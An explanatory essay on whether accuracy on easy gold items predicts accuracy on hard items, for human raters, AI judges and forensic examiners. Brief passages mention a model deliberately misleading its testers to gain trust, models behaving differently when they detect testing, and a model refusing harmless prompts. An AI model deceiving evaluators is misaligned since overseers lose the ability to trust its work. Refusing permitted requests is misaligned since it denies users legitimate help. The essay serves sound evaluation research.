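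Systematic errors could be another reason to prefer easy labels. Hase and colleagues trained models on easy labels and on hard labels with twice the error rate. Training on easy labels gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. If raters' mistakes on hard items are also more systematic, as seems likely, the advantage of easy labels could be larger.

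### Who judges the hard outputs

The proposal makes raters' accuracy on hard items irrelevant only if they never have to judge the model's hard outputs. In ordinary RLHF, some of the comparisons raters make may be hard, in which case their accuracy on hard items still matters, even if most of the training data is easy.

Rater accuracy on hard items also matters if raters decide whether training has worked. In Sun and colleagues' diagram of their approach, people supervise models on easy tasks and "evaluate them on hard tasks". In the experiments, the researchers evaluated the models against known answers. The models received no labels for hard problems, but during training the researchers chose the best version of each reinforcement-learning model using known answers to 500 other problems from all five difficulty levels, including the hard ones.

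Without those answers, a developer might ask raters to choose between two versions of a model. Suppose one solves 60% of hard problems and gives plain explanations, while the other solves 45% but gives more convincing ones. Raters who can't check the solutions may choose the worse model, however accurate their easy training labels were.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure transfer only on questions with reliable answers, and that their results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions. The models may also have seen some of the test questions during their initial training. Both limitations could make transfer look better than it would be on unsolved problems.

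In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for AI systems that do safety research. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. But if people can't tell whether such an experiment works, they can't directly measure whether the training succeeded. The developer would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training will generalise or a better way to judge the hard task.

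Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't. To test the whole proposal on such tasks, researchers could have non-experts label the items they find easy, train a model on those labels, and have experts score the model's work on the hard items. If the non-experts also judged that work, researchers could compare their judgments with the experts' scores to see how accurate the non-experts were, and whether those who did best on the easy items also did best on the hard ones.

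## Is checking a model on easy items the same as screening a person on them?

Developers increasingly use a language model as the rater, giving it a question and one or more answers and asking for a verdict. To justify this, they usually show that the model's verdicts match known answers on some test set. They then rely on the model for items whose answers aren't known, as they would with a person who passed the same kind of test, and this inference can fail in the same way. But models differ from people in ways that make an easy-item score simpler to measure and harder to interpret.

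### What is easy for people and for models

A requester choosing easy gold items for people can usually trust their own sense of what is easy, because items that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others. Relying on that sense is riskier with a model. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each item's difficulty by the expected failure rate of an average person.

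The models made more errors on items that people expected to be harder. But they also failed some very easy ones, and only GPT-4 on the science questions had a range of easy items with almost no errors. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on medium and hard items. When a person fails several easy items, a requester can reasonably expect poor work on hard ones, but that inference would have been much weaker with these models.

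People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Model errors and checking errors were both rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

These results are dated, because the study left out models that reason at length before answering and the best models have improved greatly since. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by slightly later models, such as o1-preview, but hand-picked examples don't show how common the failures were.

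*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors on easy items are therefore now rare, even on prompts the researchers selected because some earlier model got them wrong.

The models' remaining errors don't follow what people find difficult. Before choosing the final prompts, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidates. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). Models were 98% accurate on the mathematical and rule-following prompts and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −.64.

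That correlation may not hold for ordinary tasks, because only prompts that a model had failed could become candidates. Still, it is a good reason not to choose a model's gold items based on what people find easy. Kordi and colleagues' finding that human and model difficulty are only weakly related is another reason.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) shows a similar mismatch in judging summaries. People and models can agree on how good the summaries are but differ on which ones are hard to judge. A model could therefore match people's scores on average and still be unreliable on summaries that people find easy to judge. Features of the summaries and their sources partly predict where this happens, so a requester could send some of those summaries to people instead.

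### Cheap and repeated tests

In the earlier example, telling two strong raters apart took about 590 easy items each, far more than most applicants would tolerate. A model can answer that many quickly and cheaply, so a developer can measure the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy. The ceiling effect is therefore a smaller problem with models, but even a precise score on easy items doesn't measure accuracy on hard ones.

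A developer can also ask a model the same question repeatedly, which a person would remember. Kelly and colleagues asked every prompt six times and grouped the prompts into families of four, each with an original and three close variants. If a model gets $c$ of the six attempts right, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One miss in six therefore cuts a prompt's score to a third. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts gives the chance that all sixteen attempts in a family succeed. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

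If each attempt failed independently 3% of the time, all sixteen would succeed only 61% of the time. The models got all sixteen right more often than that because their failures were concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and gave four correct answers in a row to the same prompt 97.5% of the time. It got nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong, so repeating a prompt added almost no information.

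Testing a model on variants of an item is more informative than repeating the item. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so a model could pass an easy gold item and fail a near copy of it. A developer should therefore test a model on many different items, including close variants, before repeating any.

A model's results also depend on its settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual families. This resembles a rater who qualifies without time pressure and then hurries through the work, except that the developer can keep the model's setting the same.

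### Carelessness and familiar test items

People get tired, lose interest and sometimes cheat. They also make mistakes when they are trying. On the prompts that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 91% of the time, and a reviewer attributed all 50 wrong answers to human error rather than ambiguous prompts.

A model doesn't get bored, so its accuracy shouldn't decline over a long batch of similar items unless someone changes the model or its settings. Its test score is therefore a better guide than a person's to later work of the same kind. But an easy test is also much less useful for a model, because with people it is mainly a way to catch carelessness.

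Models have their own ways of failing to answer, such as refusing harmless prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 1.6% of the attempts in Kelly and colleagues' test, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 percentage points.

A model may also have seen the test items, or very similar ones, during training. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report in *JudgeBench* that the strongest reward model scored up to 97% on an older set of mathematics and coding comparisons, while the top reward models scored only 64% on the new set. They suspect that the older scores were inflated, because developers widely used one of the older set's source datasets for training. But the new comparisons were also harder, so we can't tell from the gap how much familiarity contributed.

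Crowd workers who recognise gold items create a similar problem, but they have to remember or share the items. A model can learn the items from its training data without anyone intending it. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private to reduce this risk. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

### Judges on easy and hard comparisons

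Tan and colleagues built their test by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

GPT-4o scored 57% with the better of two prompts, whereas a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4o's score as only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 81%. These models are all out of date, so their scores are poor evidence of how well current models judge.

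The comparison between judges is less out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 64% to 57% on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, but lost by 45% to 54% on pairs it had written itself. Each model did worse than the other when judging its own answers, so a test built from one model's outputs could select the wrong judge for another model's outputs.

A more direct check is to score the same judges on easy and hard versions of one task. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI agents' plans for using software tools. The judges marked four aspects of each plan, such as whether it used the right tools, and a program scored the same aspects against the correct plan. Requests to the agents came in easy, medium and hard versions, with vaguer wording in the harder ones. In some tests the judges also saw the correct plan. The table shows how closely the judges' marks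 agreed with the program's, averaged over plans from five models.

| Judge | Easy, correct plan shown | Easy, not shown | Hard, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.3% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 90.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5% | 89.6% | 77.9% |
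| Prometheus-2 | 62.6% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

When the judges didn't see the correct plan, their rank on easy requests predicted their rank on hard ones well. Among the six general-purpose models, the rank correlation between easy and hard scores is .94, though some of the models are nearly tied. Prometheus-2, a model built specifically for judging, came last by a wide margin on both. But easy scores overstated the other six models' agreement with the program on hard requests by about 12 percentage points.

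The first column would have been a poor qualification test, since its rank correlation with the last column is about −.1 among the same six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the six when it saw the correct plan, apparently because it penalised workable plans that ordered the steps differently. A developer who tests judges with the answers in view could easily pick the wrong one for use without answers.

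The 12-point drop is partly due to the instructions, which told judges to start from full marks when they didn't see the correct plan. Starting from half marks raised agreement on hard requests by 4 to 6 points for plans from the two weakest models, but by no more than one point for the other three.

Other recent tests also show the ceiling effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and changing the model shifted accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points overall but 12.7 on ambiguous items. If "ambiguous" means that the judges disagreed, some of that increase follows from the definition.

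A model that ranks high on one task can rank much lower on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 541,000 judgements by 21 models and reports that some models moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Models that gave the same verdict when asked again also often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position, so a model's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate.

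### Copies and crowds

In the earlier example, a vote among nine raters was far more accurate than any one of them because their mistakes were independent. If nine copies of one model make identical mistakes, their vote is no more accurate than a single copy. Voting over repeated runs of one model cancels only the errors that vary from run to run, and GPT-6.2 Astra made very few such errors on Kelly and colleagues' prompts.

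Using different models helps less than hoped. On Verma and colleagues' hard requests, a panel of all six general-purpose judges scored 79.5% without the correct plans, about the same as the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 wrong verdicts that one judge gave on HealthBench, the medical test described earlier. Three other models repeated those verdicts 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but the models probably shared real errors too.

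People also share mistakes, as the vote among OpenAI's three raters suggested, so combining their labels cancels only some of their errors. A developer who replaces a thousand raters with one model loses even that protection. One unnoticed weakness then affects every label, so it is more important to find out how the model fails on hard items before using it.

### Extending trust to work nobody can check

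In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers whether developers could trust AI systems to do AI safety research. People can check some of this work, such as experiments, but find it much harder to check conceptual arguments about future systems. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work directly and evaluating the process that produced it. When people can't evaluate the work itself well, they have to rely more on evaluating the process.

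A developer can evaluate the process by studying how a model generalises. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. The developer could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it succeeds, that is some evidence that it will also succeed on level 3. This is better than an ordinary easy quiz because the test is harder than the training problems. The developer can also repeat the test with many models and subject areas to learn when success carries over to harder problems, whereas a requester can't retrain the same rater hundreds of times.

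The obvious objection is that the step from level 2 to level 3 may differ from the step before it. Verma and colleagues' results illustrate this, although they tested judges without training them. Without the correct plans, the six general-purpose judges averaged 90.5% agreement on easy requests and 86.5% on medium ones. That trend would predict about 82.5% on hard requests, but the actual figure was 78.6%. The steps in difficulty weren't equal, since many medium requests were little more than rewordings of the easy ones. But a developer also wouldn't know the size of the last step if nobody could check the hardest work.

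Conceptual research is a harder case, because even its easier problems often lack agreed answers. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of work but suggests some substitutes. Developers could use narrow philosophical questions on which experts mostly agree, or forecasts of events that happened after a model's training data ends. They could also plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help. These would be useful gold items, though planted mistakes may be easier to find than a model's own.

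A second objection is that training can hide errors instead of removing them. In a summary, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. If so, a model's record on checkable work would become less representative of its uncheckable work as training continued. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that separate AI research results may share assumptions and methods, so ten reassuring results could be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

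Carlsmith replies to such worries partly by arguing that the AI systems need only match top human researchers, not produce work far beyond human understanding. Other sciences need good evaluation too, so companies have commercial reasons to develop it. But a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* at the online forum LessWrong objects that objective measures such as revenue eventually test work on making AI more capable, while safety work depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that developers can repeat a failed training run but might not get a second try after a safety measure fails.

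Carlsmith therefore mainly proposes automating experimental safety research first, because experiments provide feedback, and using it to study how well trust extends to harder work instead of guessing. A more sceptical commenter on *Automation collapse*, another LessWrong discussion, says there are still no well-developed arguments that people can recognise correct automated safety work.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that the three-level method fails if a model deliberately misleads its testers. A model that did good work at levels 1 and 2 to gain trust would pass no matter how many problems the developer checked. Developers would need other evidence to rule this out, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, which isn't possible with a human rater.

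## How can a qualification test be built and checked for hard items?

Fingerprint examiners compare a print found at a crime scene with one from a known person and decide whether both came from the same finger. Most take a proficiency test every year, and they often cite their results in court as evidence that they are competent. Critics have found that the test items are easier than many real cases, which illustrates the risk of relying on an easy test for hard work.

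### Fingerprint and firearms tests

Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) is a major provider of proficiency tests for latent print examiners. Kelley, Murrie and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Latent Print Examiners Perceive Proficiency Testing?*, report that 91% of test-takers got a perfect score on one recent CTS test. They also surveyed 322 examiners about the prints in a 2017 test. The examiners rated the prints' difficulty at 4.3 out of 10 on average, and the harder a print seemed, the more it resembled their casework. No print scored below 60 out of 100 on an automated measure of image quality.

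Casework includes worse prints than that. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston crime laboratory slips made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner and Neuman, 2021) reports that the prints in these cases had an average quality of 53.4 out of 100. Houston's examiners still made no false identifications, though they made other errors. So people who pass an easy test may also be good at hard cases, but their scores are weak evidence of it.

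People with no training can also do well on the tests. In *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* (Max, Cavise and Gutierrez, 2019), three lawyers from a public defender's office gave the consensus answer in 33 of 36 comparisons and made no false identifications. However, three people is a tiny sample, and defence lawyers have an interest in showing that the tests are easy. Most examiners score slightly higher than the lawyers did, but their scores may not reflect their everyday work. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, a survey of 198 examiners, suggests that people may behave differently on a test than in casework.

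The benefit of training is much clearer on harder items. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) tested 44 examiners and 44 untrained people on 24 very difficult pairs of prints each. The examiners were right 83% of the time and the untrained people 59%. When the researchers simulated easier pairs, the gap disappeared.

Most of the examiners' advantage came from pairs of prints that didn't match. They were right on 88% of those pairs, against 48% for untrained people, but on matching pairs the figures were 77% and 70%. A hard test made up only of matching pairs would have made the examiners look only slightly better than untrained people, so hard gold items need to cover every type of answer.

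*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 CTS test in which firearms examiners did far better on an easy item than on hard ones. About 280 examiners judged whether each of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none of the bullets did. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. The other three came from a more similar gun. Only about a third of the answers on those three were correct, nearly half were "inconclusive", and 19% were false matches.

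CTS counted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. The test kits also differed. One laboratory bought two, and only one had bullets marked clearly enough for a definite answer. A wrong answer could therefore be due to the examiner's skill or to the kit.

The 60 or so examiners (22%) who made any false matches made about 160 of them, or nearly three each. The three harder bullets had all come from the same gun, so they worked almost like a single item. Similarly, a requester who writes five versions of one hard question learns much less about a rater than one who writes five unrelated questions.

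Reform has been slow. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Proficiency Testing in Friction Ridge Examination* was still a draft in 2026, open for comment until June 8. It would require laboratories to work out what their casework is like, including its complexity, and judge tests against that. OSAC's 2021 version also recommended comparing tests with casework statistically, but the 2026 draft leaves this out.

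One of the draft's rules requires test makers to confirm in a trial run that competent examiners give the expected answers. This catches faulty items, but it could also remove good items that many competent examiners get wrong, and so keep the tests easy.

### Where hard gold items can come from

A hard gold item needs an answer that the requester knows but most raters won't find. The requester can ask raters about something whose answer will become known later, such as which of two bug fixes will work or whether a mole is cancerous. The main drawback is the wait, and some answers never arrive. The items that do get answers may also be unrepresentative. If a bug crashes a program, users report it within days, but a bug that slightly corrupts the program's data can go unnoticed for years. If the requester treats every fix without a reported bug as correct, a rater who spots the hidden bug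 will be marked wrong. Some outcomes are also flukes, as in forecasting, and are weak evidence of who judged well.

Another option is to have experts settle an item slowly and then give it to raters under normal conditions. For example, a mathematician might spend a day on a proof that raters get 20 minutes to judge. This is expensive, since 60 items would cost $36,000 if two specialists each spent three hours on every item at $100 an hour. It also limits the test to questions that experts can settle with more time, while some of the real work may be hard because nobody knows how to settle it. The experts should work through their disagreements, because keeping only the items on which they agree immediately would make the test easier still.

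Planting errors takes much less work. The requester takes a correct proof, program or summary and changes one step. The answer is then known, provided the original really was correct. But a planted error may leave clues, such as a change in style or a later step that no longer follows. To check, the requester can show people both versions without the context needed to judge them and ask which one was altered. If they can tell, the item is testing the wrong skill. Planting mistakes that AI models have actually made in new places should make the items more realistic.

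Raters may also start to expect an error in every item. In the 2023 bullet test, some examiners similarly assumed that at least one bullet had to match. A test with planted errors should therefore include plenty of correct items, and raters shouldn't know the proportion.

Finally, the requester can use a checking method that is too slow or expensive for everyday work. Engineers can run a program through thousands of test cases, or mathematicians can translate a proof into a form that a computer can verify. Raters then judge the same program or proof without seeing the results. Checking an item can require anything from a few cents of computing to weeks of skilled work. However, these methods check only some qualities. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain, so raters who are good at finding bugs may not be good at judging the program as a whole.

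All four methods require that somebody can establish the answer. Using several of them helps. If the same raters do best on planted errors, on questions settled by experts and on questions whose answers arrived later, they are more likely to do best on questions that nobody can settle. If each method ranks the raters differently, the requester has little reason to trust any one of the rankings.

### Making items hard with a time limit

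*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) made questions hard by giving people very little time. Paid writers, many with literature degrees or teaching experience, read articles of several thousand words and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Five people then tried to answer each question with only 45 seconds' access to the article, while at least three others read the whole article with no time limit.

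A question counted as hard if most people missed it under a time limit. Most people without a time limit also had to consider it unambiguous, and a majority had to agree on the answer. Half of the 6,737 final questions were hard. The researchers paid writers a bonus of $1.20 for each hard question.

Collecting and checking the questions cost $9.10 each, or about $18 per hard question if only those are needed. This is far cheaper than paying specialists, because ordinary readers can supply the answers when they have time to read.

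But these questions are hard only under time pressure. When new readers answered a sample of them without a time limit, a majority vote of three was right on 89% of the hard questions and 97% of the easy ones. The hard questions may therefore measure how well people search and skim, rather than the skill needed to judge a subtle legal argument that stays difficult after a careful reading. They better represent work in which raters have to judge more material than they can read.

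The questions also became easier with practice. Accuracy under the time limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because people found better ways to search. Some questions that most people missed in the first round might have counted as easy by the end. A requester should therefore re-measure the difficulty of gold items from time to time.

### A validation study, step by step

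With enough hard gold items, a requester can check directly whether an easy test predicts accuracy on hard work.

The requester first sorts the items into difficulty bands by trying them on a separate group of raters. For two-choice items, the bands might be above 90% correct, 70% to 85%, and below 65%. These raters should not take part in the main study, because their lucky and unlucky answers helped decide which items count as hard. The trial also needs to be fairly large, because with 20 raters the measured accuracy on an item has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

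**2. The answers in the hardest band need rechecking.** Items with wrong answer keys collect there. If 60 of 300 items are truly hard and 10 of the other 240 have the wrong key, most raters will be marked wrong on those 10, and the 10 will make up one in seven items in the hard band. Even after writing or reviewing ten questions for their own qualification test, Pang and colleagues later found that one was accidentally ambiguous.

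**3. Raters should be recruited without screening.** The simplest approach is to test a random sample of applicants, including those who would fail the usual quiz. Leaving out low scorers would restrict the range of scores and weaken the correlation between accuracy on easy items and accuracy on hard ones.

**4. Every rater should get items from every band.** The items should appear in random order, with normal pay and time limits and no feedback. If there are too many for one person, each rater can get a random selection, but raw scores are then misleading because some raters get harder items than others. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, has used item response theory to adjust for this in fingerprint tests.

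**5. Raters can be required to choose an answer.** An option such as "can't tell" makes scores hard to compare. In a handwriting study that Robson and colleagues discuss, professionals were right 73% of the time and novices 80%, but professionals made errors only 4% of the time, compared with 12% for novices. The professionals had said "inconclusive" more often. Robson and colleagues suggest asking raters for a definite answer and asking separately whether there is enough evidence to give one.

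**6. Correlate the bands and correct for unreliability.** To estimate a band's reliability, the requester can split its items into two random halves and correlate raters' scores on them. If that correlation is $r_h$, the reliability of the full band is

$$R = \frac{2r_h}{1 + r_h}$$

Suppose the two halves of the easy band correlate at .40 and the two halves of the hard band at .30. The reliabilities are then .57 and .46. If the easy and hard scores correlate at .30, the corrected correlation is

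$$\frac{.30}{\sqrt{.57 \times .46}} \approx .58$$

The easy and hard bands measure overlapping but probably not identical skills. To judge how well the easy test selects raters for hard items, the requester should correct the correlation only for luck in the hard scores, which gives about .44.

### How many raters and items

The number of raters needed to detect a correlation $r$ is approximately

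$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

Here 1.96 is the value for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Detecting a correlation of .30 requires about 85 raters, and detecting one of .23 requires about 146. These correlations are reasonable to plan for because they are close to the two recent estimates, .31 and .23, of how well general mental ability tests predict job performance.

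These are observed correlations, before any correction, so they depend on the length of the test as well as on the raters. In the earlier pool of raters with a single ability, 20 easy and 20 hard items would produce an observed correlation of .27. With 60 of each, it would be about .52, because luck would affect the scores less. But if each hard item takes ten minutes, 60 of them take each rater ten hours, or 850 hours for 85 raters.

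Detecting a correlation also takes far fewer raters than measuring it precisely. If 85 raters show a correlation of .30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .09 to .48. Correcting for the same reliabilities as before gives a range of roughly .2 to .9. The requester would know that the easy test predicts something, but not whether hard items take mostly the same skill or mostly a different one. With 400 raters, the corrected range would narrow to about .4 to .75. If the requester can afford only 85 raters, the study is better used to check whether the test is useless than to estimate the correlation precisely.

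### Reading the results

The next table shows three invented results for two-choice items. In each, the requester has split raters into a top and bottom half by their scores on the easy items.

| Result | Raters | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept | Top half | 97% | 84% | 70% |
| Order kept | Bottom half | 89% | 73% | 60% |
| Order changed | Top half | 97% | 80% | 55% |
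| Order changed | Bottom half | 89% | 76% | 64% |
| Near chance | Top half | 97% | 68% | 51% |
| Near chance | Bottom half | 89% | 62% | 50% |

If accuracy declines steadily as items get harder and raters keep the same ranking, the requester can use the easy test to choose raters. Choosing the top half would raise accuracy on hard items from 65% to 70%, so the requester should plan on 70% rather than the 97%.

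If the order changes, the requester should first rule out luck. If individual scores on the hard items have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each half has about 42 raters, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 9-point reversal is very unlikely to be chance. The requester should then check which hard items the top half missed. If the errors are mostly on a few misleading items, training may fix the problem. If they are spread widely, the requester should select raters on hard gold items and use easy ones only to catch carelessness. The requester should not hire people for doing badly on easy items, because that would also let in random clickers.

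Even if the average on the hard items is near 50%, the group can include a few raters who know the answers. On 60 two-choice items, pure guessing gives scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the actual spread is much larger, some raters are probably doing better than guessing and others worse. A single high score is not enough evidence that a rater knows the answers, because the luckiest of 85 guessers will typically get about 65%. The requester can check by retesting the highest scorers on new hard items.

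If they fall back to 50%, the raters have no skill on these items for a test to select. A stricter pass mark won't help, and neither will more raters, because a vote among people who are all guessing is no more accurate than a single guess. In this case, the correlation between easy and hard scores is low because the raters don't differ in skill on the hard items, so no other test could predict hard scores better. The requester has to change the task, the tools or the raters.

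Changing the task could mean allowing more time, or splitting a long proof into steps and asking about each one. More time helped in *QuALITY*, where most people missed the hard questions in 45 seconds but groups without a time limit usually got them right. Useful tools might include a way to run the code, access to the sources behind a summary, or an AI system that points out possible errors. If raters use an AI system, the gold items should include some it gets wrong, because otherwise raters who accept every suggestion will score as well as those who check.

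Changing the raters means recruiting people with different knowledge rather than picking the best of the current pool. On the hardest fingerprints, trained examiners were far more accurate than untrained people. After any of these changes, the requester should run the hard band again with new items. If accuracy is still near 50%, the labels aren't worth buying.
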